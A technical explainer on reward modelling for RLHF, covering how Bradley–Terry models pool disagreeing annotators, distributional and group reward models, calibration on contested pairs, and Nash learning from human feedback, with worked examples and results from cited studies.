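With many annotators, BT training ranks responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking matches the one given by the average of people's own scores if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more about some responses than others.

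In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Seeing it does them little harm, while low-income students need it to learn how they can afford college. Showing the information is better on average, but an assistant trained on the pooled labels learns to leave it out.

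Shirali and colleagues argue that the average score across types of users is the natural target for a single policy. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores give a well-defined target. Adding a constant to all of one type's scores changes none of its choices, so a well-defined target can't depend on that constant. A rule that protects the worst-off type does depend on it, because the constant can change which type counts as worst off. The constant doesn't affect which response has the highest weighted sum.

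They then construct a case where BT favours a response that no group feels strongly about. One third of users score long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the scores for long and short, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either short or long ones, so BT ranks them first.

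As in the example with 60% and 95%, BT reproduces these pooled rates exactly, so a general preference model would learn the same rates. The practical effect depends on how strongly the policy is optimized. BT scores medium summaries only 0.013 higher than the others. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, optimizing for these scores makes medium summaries about 1.1 times as likely, relative to the others, as before training. Optimizing for the average scores would instead make long or short summaries about 28 times as likely relative to medium ones.

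Pooled labels underweight strong preferences because the sigmoid compresses large score differences. In the first example, the minority's score difference (2.94) is about seven times the majority's (0.41), but its choice rate is only 4.5 times as far from 50%. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) describes the same problem with the standard method, which can give weak preferences too much influence relative to strong ones. Underweighting strong preferences isn't always a defect, because a score difference also reflects how consistently someone chooses, and a developer may not want the most consistent annotators to count for more.

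Shirali and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for the four answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party. "C", the second least enthusiastic answer, had the highest average win rate, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "D", "not at all likely", had the highest average score. A moderate change in how often each answer appears as an alternative also changed which answer had the highest win rate. The survey shows that real groups can differ enough to change the ranking, but respondents were reporting their own plans rather than comparing a chatbot's responses, so it doesn't show how often this happens in RLHF data.

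Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to rank above B can choose a poor response C over B, which lowers B's win rate even if the annotator never compares A with B.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and predicts

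P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a large σ. The other version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

DPL can measure how much the hidden differences matter, using the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. A low share suggests that something outside the prompt and response affects the labels.

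They tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts largely reveal which criterion applies, since most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests and most harmlessness prompts try to elicit harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on the original data therefore learned to apply the right criterion to each prompt, and pooling did little damage. To hide the criterion, they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original criterion as a check, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

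They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, the share of variance explained was 0.89 on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on the combined data. For the ten-score version, the corresponding shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The next test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these pairs where the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of held-out helpfulness comparisons where the reward model agreed with the human annotators.

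| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| BT | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| BT | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalizes responses on which the two criteria conflict. With average scores, both versions of DPL did worse than BT on jailbreaks, so the improvement came from the cautious score, which can't be computed from a model that outputs a single number per response.

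The best result, 13.4%, corresponds to 25 harmful choices out of 187, compared with 47 for BT. These rates differ by about three standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The other cautious model made 38 harmful choices, only about one standard error fewer than BT. The test used existing responses rather than a policy trained on the cautious score, so it isn't clear how that score would hold up under optimization.

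DPL also can't fully describe pooled preferences, because it draws the two responses' scores independently even though the same person judges both. In the Condorcet example, each response is the favourite of one group, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third, so all three have the same distribution of scores. A DPL model that learned these distributions correctly would predict 50% for every pair and miss the cycle.

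### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Ordinary preference data may not contain enough information to find the groups and model each one instead of pooling their labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two responses, in which everyone gives A a score of 0. In one population, half the people give B a score of 3 and half give it −1. In another, half give B a score of 1 and half give it −3. If everyone always picks the response they score higher, the labels split evenly in both populations, so no amount of anonymous data can distinguish them. Yet the average score favours B in the first population and A in the second.

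With anonymous labels, a developer can't even tell whether annotators have a lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives at least three possible explanations for an even split. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may always prefer A and half B, or everyone may consider the responses equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. Averaging more labels helps if the choices are random, a lasting split calls for personalization, and indifference is a reason to let annotators abstain.

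Asking the same person twice reveals a lasting split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between two people) − (one person's disagreement with themselves) = τ / 2

where τ measures how much preferences vary between people. In the first example, two random annotators disagree 47% of the time. Someone from the majority gives a different answer the second time 48% of the time and someone from the minority 9.5%, for an average of 33%. The gap of 14.5 points shows that people differ in lasting ways. Detecting a gap this large takes about 175 comparisons that one person judges twice and another 175 that two people judge.

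The formula assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's preferences. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, which makes the lasting disagreement look larger. Developers can reduce this effect by leaving time between the two questions. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

Even repeated labels on single pairs don't show how people's preferences on different pairs are related. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, and if people always follow their rankings, everyone gives the same answer when asked about a pair twice. But nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of the second population does.

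Asking each annotator to rank three responses would separate these populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that this richer feedback is necessary when annotators' types are unknown. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related extensions of DPO that simultaneously estimate the hidden types and train a policy for each.

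Binary labels can be enough if the developer records who gave them. An annotator who chooses A over B and then B over C gives much of the information in a ranking of all three. Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of annotator labels every comparison, a DPO-style loss can find the best policy for the average score, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the rest, and suggest training a reward model for each type instead.

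Assumptions about the groups can also make up for missing information. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of BT rankings to pooled choices among 50 items. The items form 1,225 pairs, and a mixture of two BT rankings has only 99 parameters, so there are far more pair rates than parameters to estimate. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well and did worse with five. Typical preference datasets compare each response only once, so their pairs don't overlap in this way.

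### Separate scores or a general preference model

A general preference model and a set of separate BT models can both remove the misspecification that pooling creates, but they do different things. For the noisy Condorcet example, where the pooled rates are 59%, the table shows how accurately each approach predicts one annotator's choices with unlimited data.

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One BT score | 50% |
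| Best single ranking | 53% |
| General preference model, group unknown | 59% |
| Separate BT model for each group, group known | 91% |

The general preference model reproduces the pooled cycle exactly, but its accuracy can't exceed 59%, the highest any model can reach without information about who is choosing. Each group's preferences are transitive, so a BT model that is given the group reaches 91%. Adding the group raises accuracy by 32 points, compared with 6 to 9 points from allowing cycles in the pooled model.

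The same applies to the trained policy. If it always writes A, group 1 gets its favourite, group 3 its second choice and group 2 its last. A method such as Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, would write A, B and C equally often. This treats the groups more evenly, but each group gets its favourite only a third of the time, and the average score across the groups is zero either way. A separate policy for each group would give every group its favourite every time.

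Liu, Long and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, with no KL penalty and no ties, Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. This requires a cycle in the majority preferences, so the presence of a minority isn't enough. If 90% of people rank A first and 10% rank it last, A beats every other response, and Nash learning produces only A. A cycle among weaker responses doesn't change this. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the preferences. The policy produces only the fourth, which BT also ranks first.

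Disagreement between groups is an argument against one shared score, but not necessarily for models that allow cycles. Those models are easier to justify when the developer can't find out who the user is and must serve everyone with one policy, or when individuals' own preferences are cyclic, which separate BT models can't represent. When the product has information about the user, including it in the reward model's input may be enough for BT to work.

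### Gains from separate reward models

In the HH-RLHF experiment, the BT model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted human helpfulness choices 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the BT model trained on both criteria. The helpfulness model was trained on about half as many distinct comparisons for twice as many epochs, so extra data doesn't explain its 4.4-point lead.

That lead is larger than GPM's 1.3-point gain over BT on Llama-3.1-8B, though the two figures come from different tests. It also probably overstates the gain from separating ordinary annotators, because the researchers chose criteria that often conflict and randomized which one applied. The groups were sets of instructions, which the developer could easily record, whereas people's lasting differences in taste may be smaller and harder to identify.

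None of these experiments measures how much a reward model for each group or person improves predictions of real annotators' choices between chatbot responses. The Pew analysis didn't train a reward model on responses. Chawla and colleagues report that a mixture of rankings better predicts held-out choices, but language models made those choices. To measure the gain, a developer could keep annotator identities, train a pooled model and group models on the same comparisons, and test both on new choices from the same annotators. The test should also include a pooled model that takes each annotator's group as an input, to separate the benefit of knowing the group from the benefit of training separate networks.

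Average accuracy can make the gain look unimportant. Suppose 10% of annotators disagree with the rest on 20% of comparisons, and everyone chooses their preferred response 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the results are as follows.

| Test labels from | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90% of annotators) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Minority (10% of annotators) | 74.0% | 90.0% |
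| Everyone | 88.4% | 90.0% |

The pooled model loses only 1.6 points of accuracy overall, but it loses 16 points for the minority, and where the groups disagree it predicts the minority's choices correctly only 10% of the time. A developer who saw only the overall figure might dismiss the loss as too small to matter. Even a perfect general preference model would have the same 74% accuracy for the minority, because most of the pooled labels on each contested pair would still favor the larger group's choice.

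## Prompts on which annotators split

How much a pooled reward model fails a minority depends on how often annotators disagree, which can't be measured from a dataset with one label per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and published the individual labels, which earlier releases had combined. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators split on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

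The Bradley–Terry model (BT) can represent an even split by giving both responses the same score. But when annotators split, BT reward models often score one response above the other by about as much as they would if everyone preferred it. Part of that overconfidence comes from how developers combine labels, and a different preference model wouldn't remove that part. BT itself, however, can't distinguish people who don't care which response they get from two camps with strong opposite preferences.

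### Why annotators disagree

MultiPref annotators could call a preference slight or significant, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. The researchers called a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was significant.

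Agreement was low overall. The study reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each cause. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to about 160%.

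| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting | 20 | 32 |
| Ambiguous request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical difficulty | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4 | 4 |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
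| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, so people would understandably disagree about which is better.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The table supports this only in part. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as made-up facts that some annotators missed, but no row covers annotators who rushed or clicked the wrong button. Many pairs also differ in length, so a careless label can easily be attributed to length. Distinguishing carelessness from lasting preferences requires repeated labels from the same person.

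*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the crowdworkers and screened experts in MultiPref, where two of each labeled every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Chance alone could produce a figure this high. If every annotator chose the more popular response 82% of the time, with no ties and no difference between the groups, the figure would be 8.8%.

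Jha also found that the two groups' majority labels differed about as often when the models that wrote the responses were far apart in quality (51%) as when they were close (48%). Near-ties therefore don't seem to explain all of the disagreement.

### What reward models predict on split pairs

For each dataset, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained two BT reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%.

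| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 66.3 | 58.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Annotators diverged | 79.8 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 69.4 |

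On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner. They were most confident when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, although a 50% prediction is most justified for these pairs. This is probably because the two responses in such pairs are very different, such as a long list and a one-line answer, and large differences in text tend to produce large differences in score.

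The effect on a trained policy can be large. Suppose people are evenly divided between two responses, but the reward model assigns one of them a 66.3% chance of being preferred, the average in the table. The score difference is then 0.68, and training with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 multiplies the favoured response's probability relative to the other's by about four. With the 79.8% average from majority labels, the factor is about 16.

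These averages don't show that 66% is wrong for every diverging pair, since a three-to-one vote also counts as diverging and 75% may be the right prediction for it. However, the predictions differ strikingly little between agreed and diverging pairs.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the labels

Majority voting makes the model learn a stronger preference than people have. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of a panel of three prefers A 78.4% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five 83.7% of the time. A BT model trained on the majority label of three learns the 78.4% rate, so its score difference is 1.29 instead of 0.85. This has the same effect on the policy as cutting β by a third.

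The results fit this explanation. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was 76.2% confident on average, but its preferred response matched individual annotators' choices 66.3% of the time. The model trained on all labels was 64.7% confident and matched their choices 64.8% of the time. On HelpSteer2, the majority-label model was 72.5% confident and 68.3% accurate, while the all-label model was 68.8% confident and 67.8% accurate. The averages may treat ties differently, so the match isn't exact, but keeping every label seems to remove most of the average overconfidence without replacing BT.

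The MultiPref model trained on all labels is calibrated on average but can't distinguish contested pairs from those annotators agree on. One cause is sparse data. Four labels per pair give little information about how a population divides, and most preference datasets have only one. With one label per pair, a model can reduce its training loss by predicting every label with near certainty, and only training on similar pairs limits this.

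*ResponseRank* (2025) instead uses the individual labels to measure preference strength. It trains the reward model on the agreement among MultiPref's four annotators, weighted by whether each preference was clear or slight. This encourages closer BT-style scores on split pairs. But strong disagreement among annotators also counts as a weak preference under this measure.

### Indifference and opposed camps

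Suppose annotators split 50–50 between two responses on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, nobody minds which response they get. On the second, half want a direct answer and consider a refusal useless, while the other half consider the direct answer dangerous. BT correctly predicts the choices in both cases by giving the two responses equal scores.

A general preference model (GPM) would also predict 50% for both prompts. This part of the problem is therefore a reason to predict something other than pooled choice probabilities, rather than to replace BT with GPM.

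Zhang, Wang and colleagues' main alternative is a version of distributional preference learning that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, and also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as normally distributed. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the annotators' labels.

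The extra labels make the two prompts distinguishable. If the average difference is zero, BT and this model both predict an even split, but the predicted labels depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The first row looks like indifference, and the second looks like two groups that disagree. The second could also come from annotators whose preferences are strong but inconsistent, and labels from different people can't rule that out. If annotators could only pick A or B, both rows would show the same 50%.

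*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes a similar case for OPRM, whose distribution over ratings can have two peaks, one for each group of annotators. But OPRM's basic training uses only labels of which response won, and these provide little information about whether a response's ratings have one peak or two.

### Can a reward model detect a split?

To test this, the researchers measured how well each model could pick out pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of this kind ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without such a split, so 0.5 is chance. They ranked pairs by how close the predicted preference was to 50% for BT, and by the predicted spread for the distributional models.

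| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| BT, all labels | 64.8 | 0.438 | 67.8 | 0.489 |
| Mean and deviation, earlier method | 53.3 | 0.549 | 57.4 | 0.573 |
| Mean and deviation, new method | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | n/a | n/a | 65.9 | 0.648 |

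The best distributional model's AUROC was about 0.16 higher than BT's on each dataset. The MultiPref test set had only 74 pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Detection is still weak, since even the best model ranks a divisive pair above a non-divisive one only about 65% of the time.

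On both datasets, the new mean-and-deviation model's pairwise accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than the better BT model's, so a developer looking only at accuracy would see no reason to switch.

The AUROC gain also doesn't isolate the effect of BT's formula, because BT used only which response each annotator preferred, while the new method also used ties and preference strength. The model with the best result on HelpSteer2 predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5 and flagged a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely. The earlier distributional method, which ignored ties and strength as BT does, improved AUROC by 0.09 over the majority-label BT model on both datasets but lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy.

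### Where the split pairs disappear

Many datasets don't let a developer check any of this. HelpSteer2's original public release has about 10,000 pairs and excludes those with high disagreement. The full set of about 12,000 became available when its creators helped Zhang, Wang and colleagues release the individual annotations. Jha considered PRISM and HelpSteer2 for a comparison of annotator groups but couldn't use either. In PRISM, only one participant rates each conversation, and the HelpSteer2 files that Jha examined had combined scores without annotator identities.

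Filtering out evenly split pairs raises the highest possible pairwise accuracy, because every model is right half of the time on those pairs, whichever response it prefers. Suppose 24% of a test set is evenly split and annotators agree 90% of the time on the rest. The highest possible accuracy is 80.4%, and dropping the split pairs raises it to 90%. Any difference between BT and a general model on the remaining pairs also looks bigger, because the split pairs no longer dilute it. So filtering doesn't hide the cost of strong cycles, but it does hide overconfidence on the removed pairs and the gap between the camps. Pooled accuracy wouldn't have measured either of those anyway.

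Filtering the training data does more damage, because the reward model then has to extrapolate on contested prompts, which users will still send.

Benchmarks with a fixed answer, such as RewardBench, have a related limit, because a model earns no credit on them for correctly predicting a 50–50 split. Calibration tests on this kind of data are limited in the same way. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 2.76% on the RM-Bench Normal benchmark, after fitting two adjustment parameters on half of the data. This means the model's confidence closely matched how often it picked the response marked as better. It doesn't show whether 60% of people prefer a response when the model predicts 60%.

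### AI judges also pick a side

An AI judge could in principle call contested pairs ties, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it picked a winner in them about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed on one. With the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner and 42.6% of pairs that annotators considered tied. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

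When annotators diverged over a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify.

WildBench, one of the benchmarks on which GPRL beat BT, has the same problem. The researchers used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts and read them. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. On another six, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost on five. A reward model that learned to reward caution on contested prompts could therefore produce a policy that scores worse on these benchmarks. Comparisons between BT and general preference models can't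 measure the benefit of such caution if they rely on AI judges, and may count it as a loss.

Jha found that a judge's agreement with annotators can also depend on whom the developer hired. Three open-weight judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Changing the order of the two responses had a much larger effect, reversing the same judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

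### Testing by agreement band

A better evaluation would collect several labels per pair, group the pairs by how much annotators agree, and report each reward model's accuracy and calibration for each group. The obvious approach uses the same labels to group the pairs and to test the model, which gives misleading results.

Grouping pairs by annotator agreement can make a perfect reward model look miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair, and the model predicts exactly 70% each time. With four annotators per pair, all four agree on about a quarter of the pairs by chance. On those pairs the model is right 97% of the time, so it looks 27 points underconfident. On the pairs that split two to two, it is right half of the time, so it looks 20 points overconfident. The same effect could explain some of the flat confidence in the *Diverging Preferences* results, but it can't explain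 all of it, since the distributional models could partly predict which pairs divide people.

The solution is to sort the pairs with half of the labels and test with the other half. In the example, the model is then right 70% of the time in every band, as it should be. The bands separate if the pairs really do differ, for instance if 90% of annotators prefer the same response on half of the pairs and annotators split evenly on the rest. After sorting by whether two annotators agree, a perfect model is then right on new labels 75% of the time in the agreeing band and 61% in the other. A model that predicts 70% everywhere would look calibrated on the whole test set but would be 5 points underconfident in the agreeing band and 9 points overconfident in the other.

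Measuring calibration also requires a correction for the number of annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define calibration as the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares of people who prefer a response. They note that using the observed share in place of the true share biases the result. If the true share is p and there are n annotators, this adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected error. With four annotators and an even split, the addition is 0.0625, the same as the error from a prediction that is wrong by 25 percentage points. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) for each pair, where s is the observed share, removes the bias.

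Their own experiments found that a set of several reward functions is better calibrated than the best possible single one. But the single function in that comparison puts everyone on the same side of each pair, so it can only predict 100% or 0%. BT's sigmoid can predict 50%, so the result isn't evidence against BT.

The comparison should include a BT model, a general preference model and a BT model that receives the annotator's group, all with the same backbone and labels. If the general model does better where annotators agree, BT is probably failing to fit strong cycles. If every model is overconfident on the split pairs, the problem is in the labels or the training rather than in BT. If the model that receives the group predicts individual choices much better on the split pairs, the split reflects differences between the groups. If no model does better than the others on those pairs, the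 split could come from indifference, carelessness or a disagreement that the recorded groups don't capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests separating these causes by dividing the variance in rewards between annotators who contradict themselves and annotators who are consistent but disagree with each other.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test in *Artificial Hivemind*, collecting 25 independent annotations per example on open-ended requests. With 25 labels, the standard error of the observed share is at most 10 points, compared with 25 points for four labels. They found that reward models and AI judges were less well calibrated to human ratings on responses that divided annotators. The responses were of similar overall quality, so some decline would be expected from any model. The study doesn't compare BT with a general preference model,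 and neither do Jha or Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

That comparison may need no new annotation, because MultiPref already has about 42,000 individual labels. If each half of a pair's labels came from one expert and one crowdworker, differences between the two groups would not determine which band the pair falls into. If the pairs divide evenly between the bands, a test set of 2,000 pairs would measure accuracy in each band with a standard error of about 1.5 points and leave about 8,000 pairs for training.

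## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

Testing by agreement band shows a developer where a reward model fails, but not what to change. Most of the faults described so far can be repaired while keeping the Bradley–Terry model (BT). The remedies that drop BT fix only some of those faults.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data for a BT model | Poor generalization, biased labels, missing comparisons | Cycles, lasting disagreement | New annotation |
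| Every annotator's label instead of the majority | Overconfidence from majority voting | No way to tell indifference from opposed camps | None if the labels exist |
| Distributional rewards | A split hidden behind one number | Cycles, and who wants which response | Labels for ties and strength |
| Group or personal rewards | Pooling of people who differ | Cycles within one person | Annotator identities, information about users |
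| GPM | Cycles | Disagreement, biased labels, sparse data | Almost no compute |
| Pair-input model or AI judge | Cycles, details visible only side by side | Disagreement, biased labels, order effects | About K²/2 passes for K responses |
| Stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping | How far training magnifies an error | The error itself | Some real improvement |

### What supports each remedy

Better data is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. Differences in training data alone produced the eight-point spread that Pukdee and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on more data held up better under optimization.

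New comparisons can also correct a ranking that BT gets wrong. In the earlier example with a Condorcet winner, once the policy stops writing C, a refitted BT model ranks A first. Refitting doesn't work for a cycle, because each refit moves the policy to the next response.

Training on every label is the easiest change to make, and on MultiPref it seemed to remove most of the average overconfidence while slightly lowering accuracy. Group rewards have one favourable result, the 4.4-point gain from separating helpfulness labels from harmlessness labels. The evidence for distributional rewards comes from scoring existing responses, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on those rewards would behave. GPM is also easy to try, but its 1.3-point gain on the larger base model was measured against a single BT run.

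A general preference model can also help to train a BT model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called VRPO that first fits a general model to the labels. It then trains the BT model on a loss with three parts:

- the usual loss on the labelled pairs
- minus the loss on the same pairs with the general model's predicted labels
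- plus the loss on new pairs, sampled from the reference policy, with predicted labels

The two added parts have the same average, so they cancel in expectation. They remove some of the random variation that comes from which pairs the developer happened to label. On HH-RLHF, VRPO's responses beat the baselines' 77% to 81% of the time.

Ye and colleagues split the trained policy's shortfall into one term for misspecification and others for estimation error. VRPO reduces the estimation error and leaves the misspecification term unchanged. In their theory, it gives no gain when BT and the network are both exactly right. Even without a less restrictive reward model, a developer can therefore do much better on data that BT fits badly.

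A stronger KL penalty works against any kind of error, including errors that nobody has diagnosed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so only a strong penalty gives much protection, but it also holds back correct improvements. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier.

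### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning drops the score altogether. Munos and colleagues describe training as a game between two policies. For each prompt, both players write a response. The first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response, and the second player gets the rest. Averaged over the responses each policy writes, the payoff is

P(π beats π′) = average of P(y preferred to y′), with y from π and y′ from π′

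The aim is to find the policy π* with the best worst-case result:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

This policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. Let v be the largest share of comparisons that the first player can guarantee winning. By the minimax theorem, the second player can hold the first to v, which guarantees the second player 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so their best guarantees are equal. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

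Take a cycle with uneven preferences, in which people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 80%. The best policy writes A a third of the time, B half of the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5

and it also wins exactly half of its comparisons against B and against C. BT would give B and C equal scores, because each wins 55% of its comparisons on average, and would rank A last. A policy that always wrote B would lose to A 60% of the time.

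As noted earlier, π* mixes responses only if none of them beats all the others.

Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash learning reacts more smoothly than BT reward maximization to small changes in the annotator population. In their example, three groups of annotators produce a cycle among three responses. When one group shrinks slightly, the equilibrium stays close to an even mixture, while maximizing a BT reward produces a single response. If the same group grows slightly, the BT choice jumps to a different response. But this jump happens only without a KL penalty. If that group is one percentage point smaller than a third of the population, BT scores the top response about 0.02 above the bottom one. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, a policy that started with an even mixture would write the top response only 1.22 times as often as the bottom one.

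### The game with a KL penalty

Developers usually want the policy to stay near the reference policy, so Munos and colleagues add a penalty for each player's distance from it. The regularized payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + β · KL( π′ ‖ π_ref )

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies an equation like the one for ordinary RLHF, with the win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward:

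π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats π*) / β ) / Z(x)

The penalty weakens the guarantee. Rearranging the regularized payoff gives

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 + β · [ KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) − KL( π′ ‖ π_ref ) ]

The policy still wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival that is no further from the reference policy. At β = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, a rival whose KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 units larger could win up to 58% of comparisons. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this bias unavoidable in regularized methods. They prove that another algorithm converges to the original equilibrium, but only if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition fails whenever one response beats all the others.

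### Why the game needs a preference model

The training algorithm needs the payoff for each pair of responses the policy has just generated. A run of 10,000 steps with 64 pairs per step would need 640,000 human judgments, which is too many to collect, so a preference model predicts P(y preferred to y′) instead.

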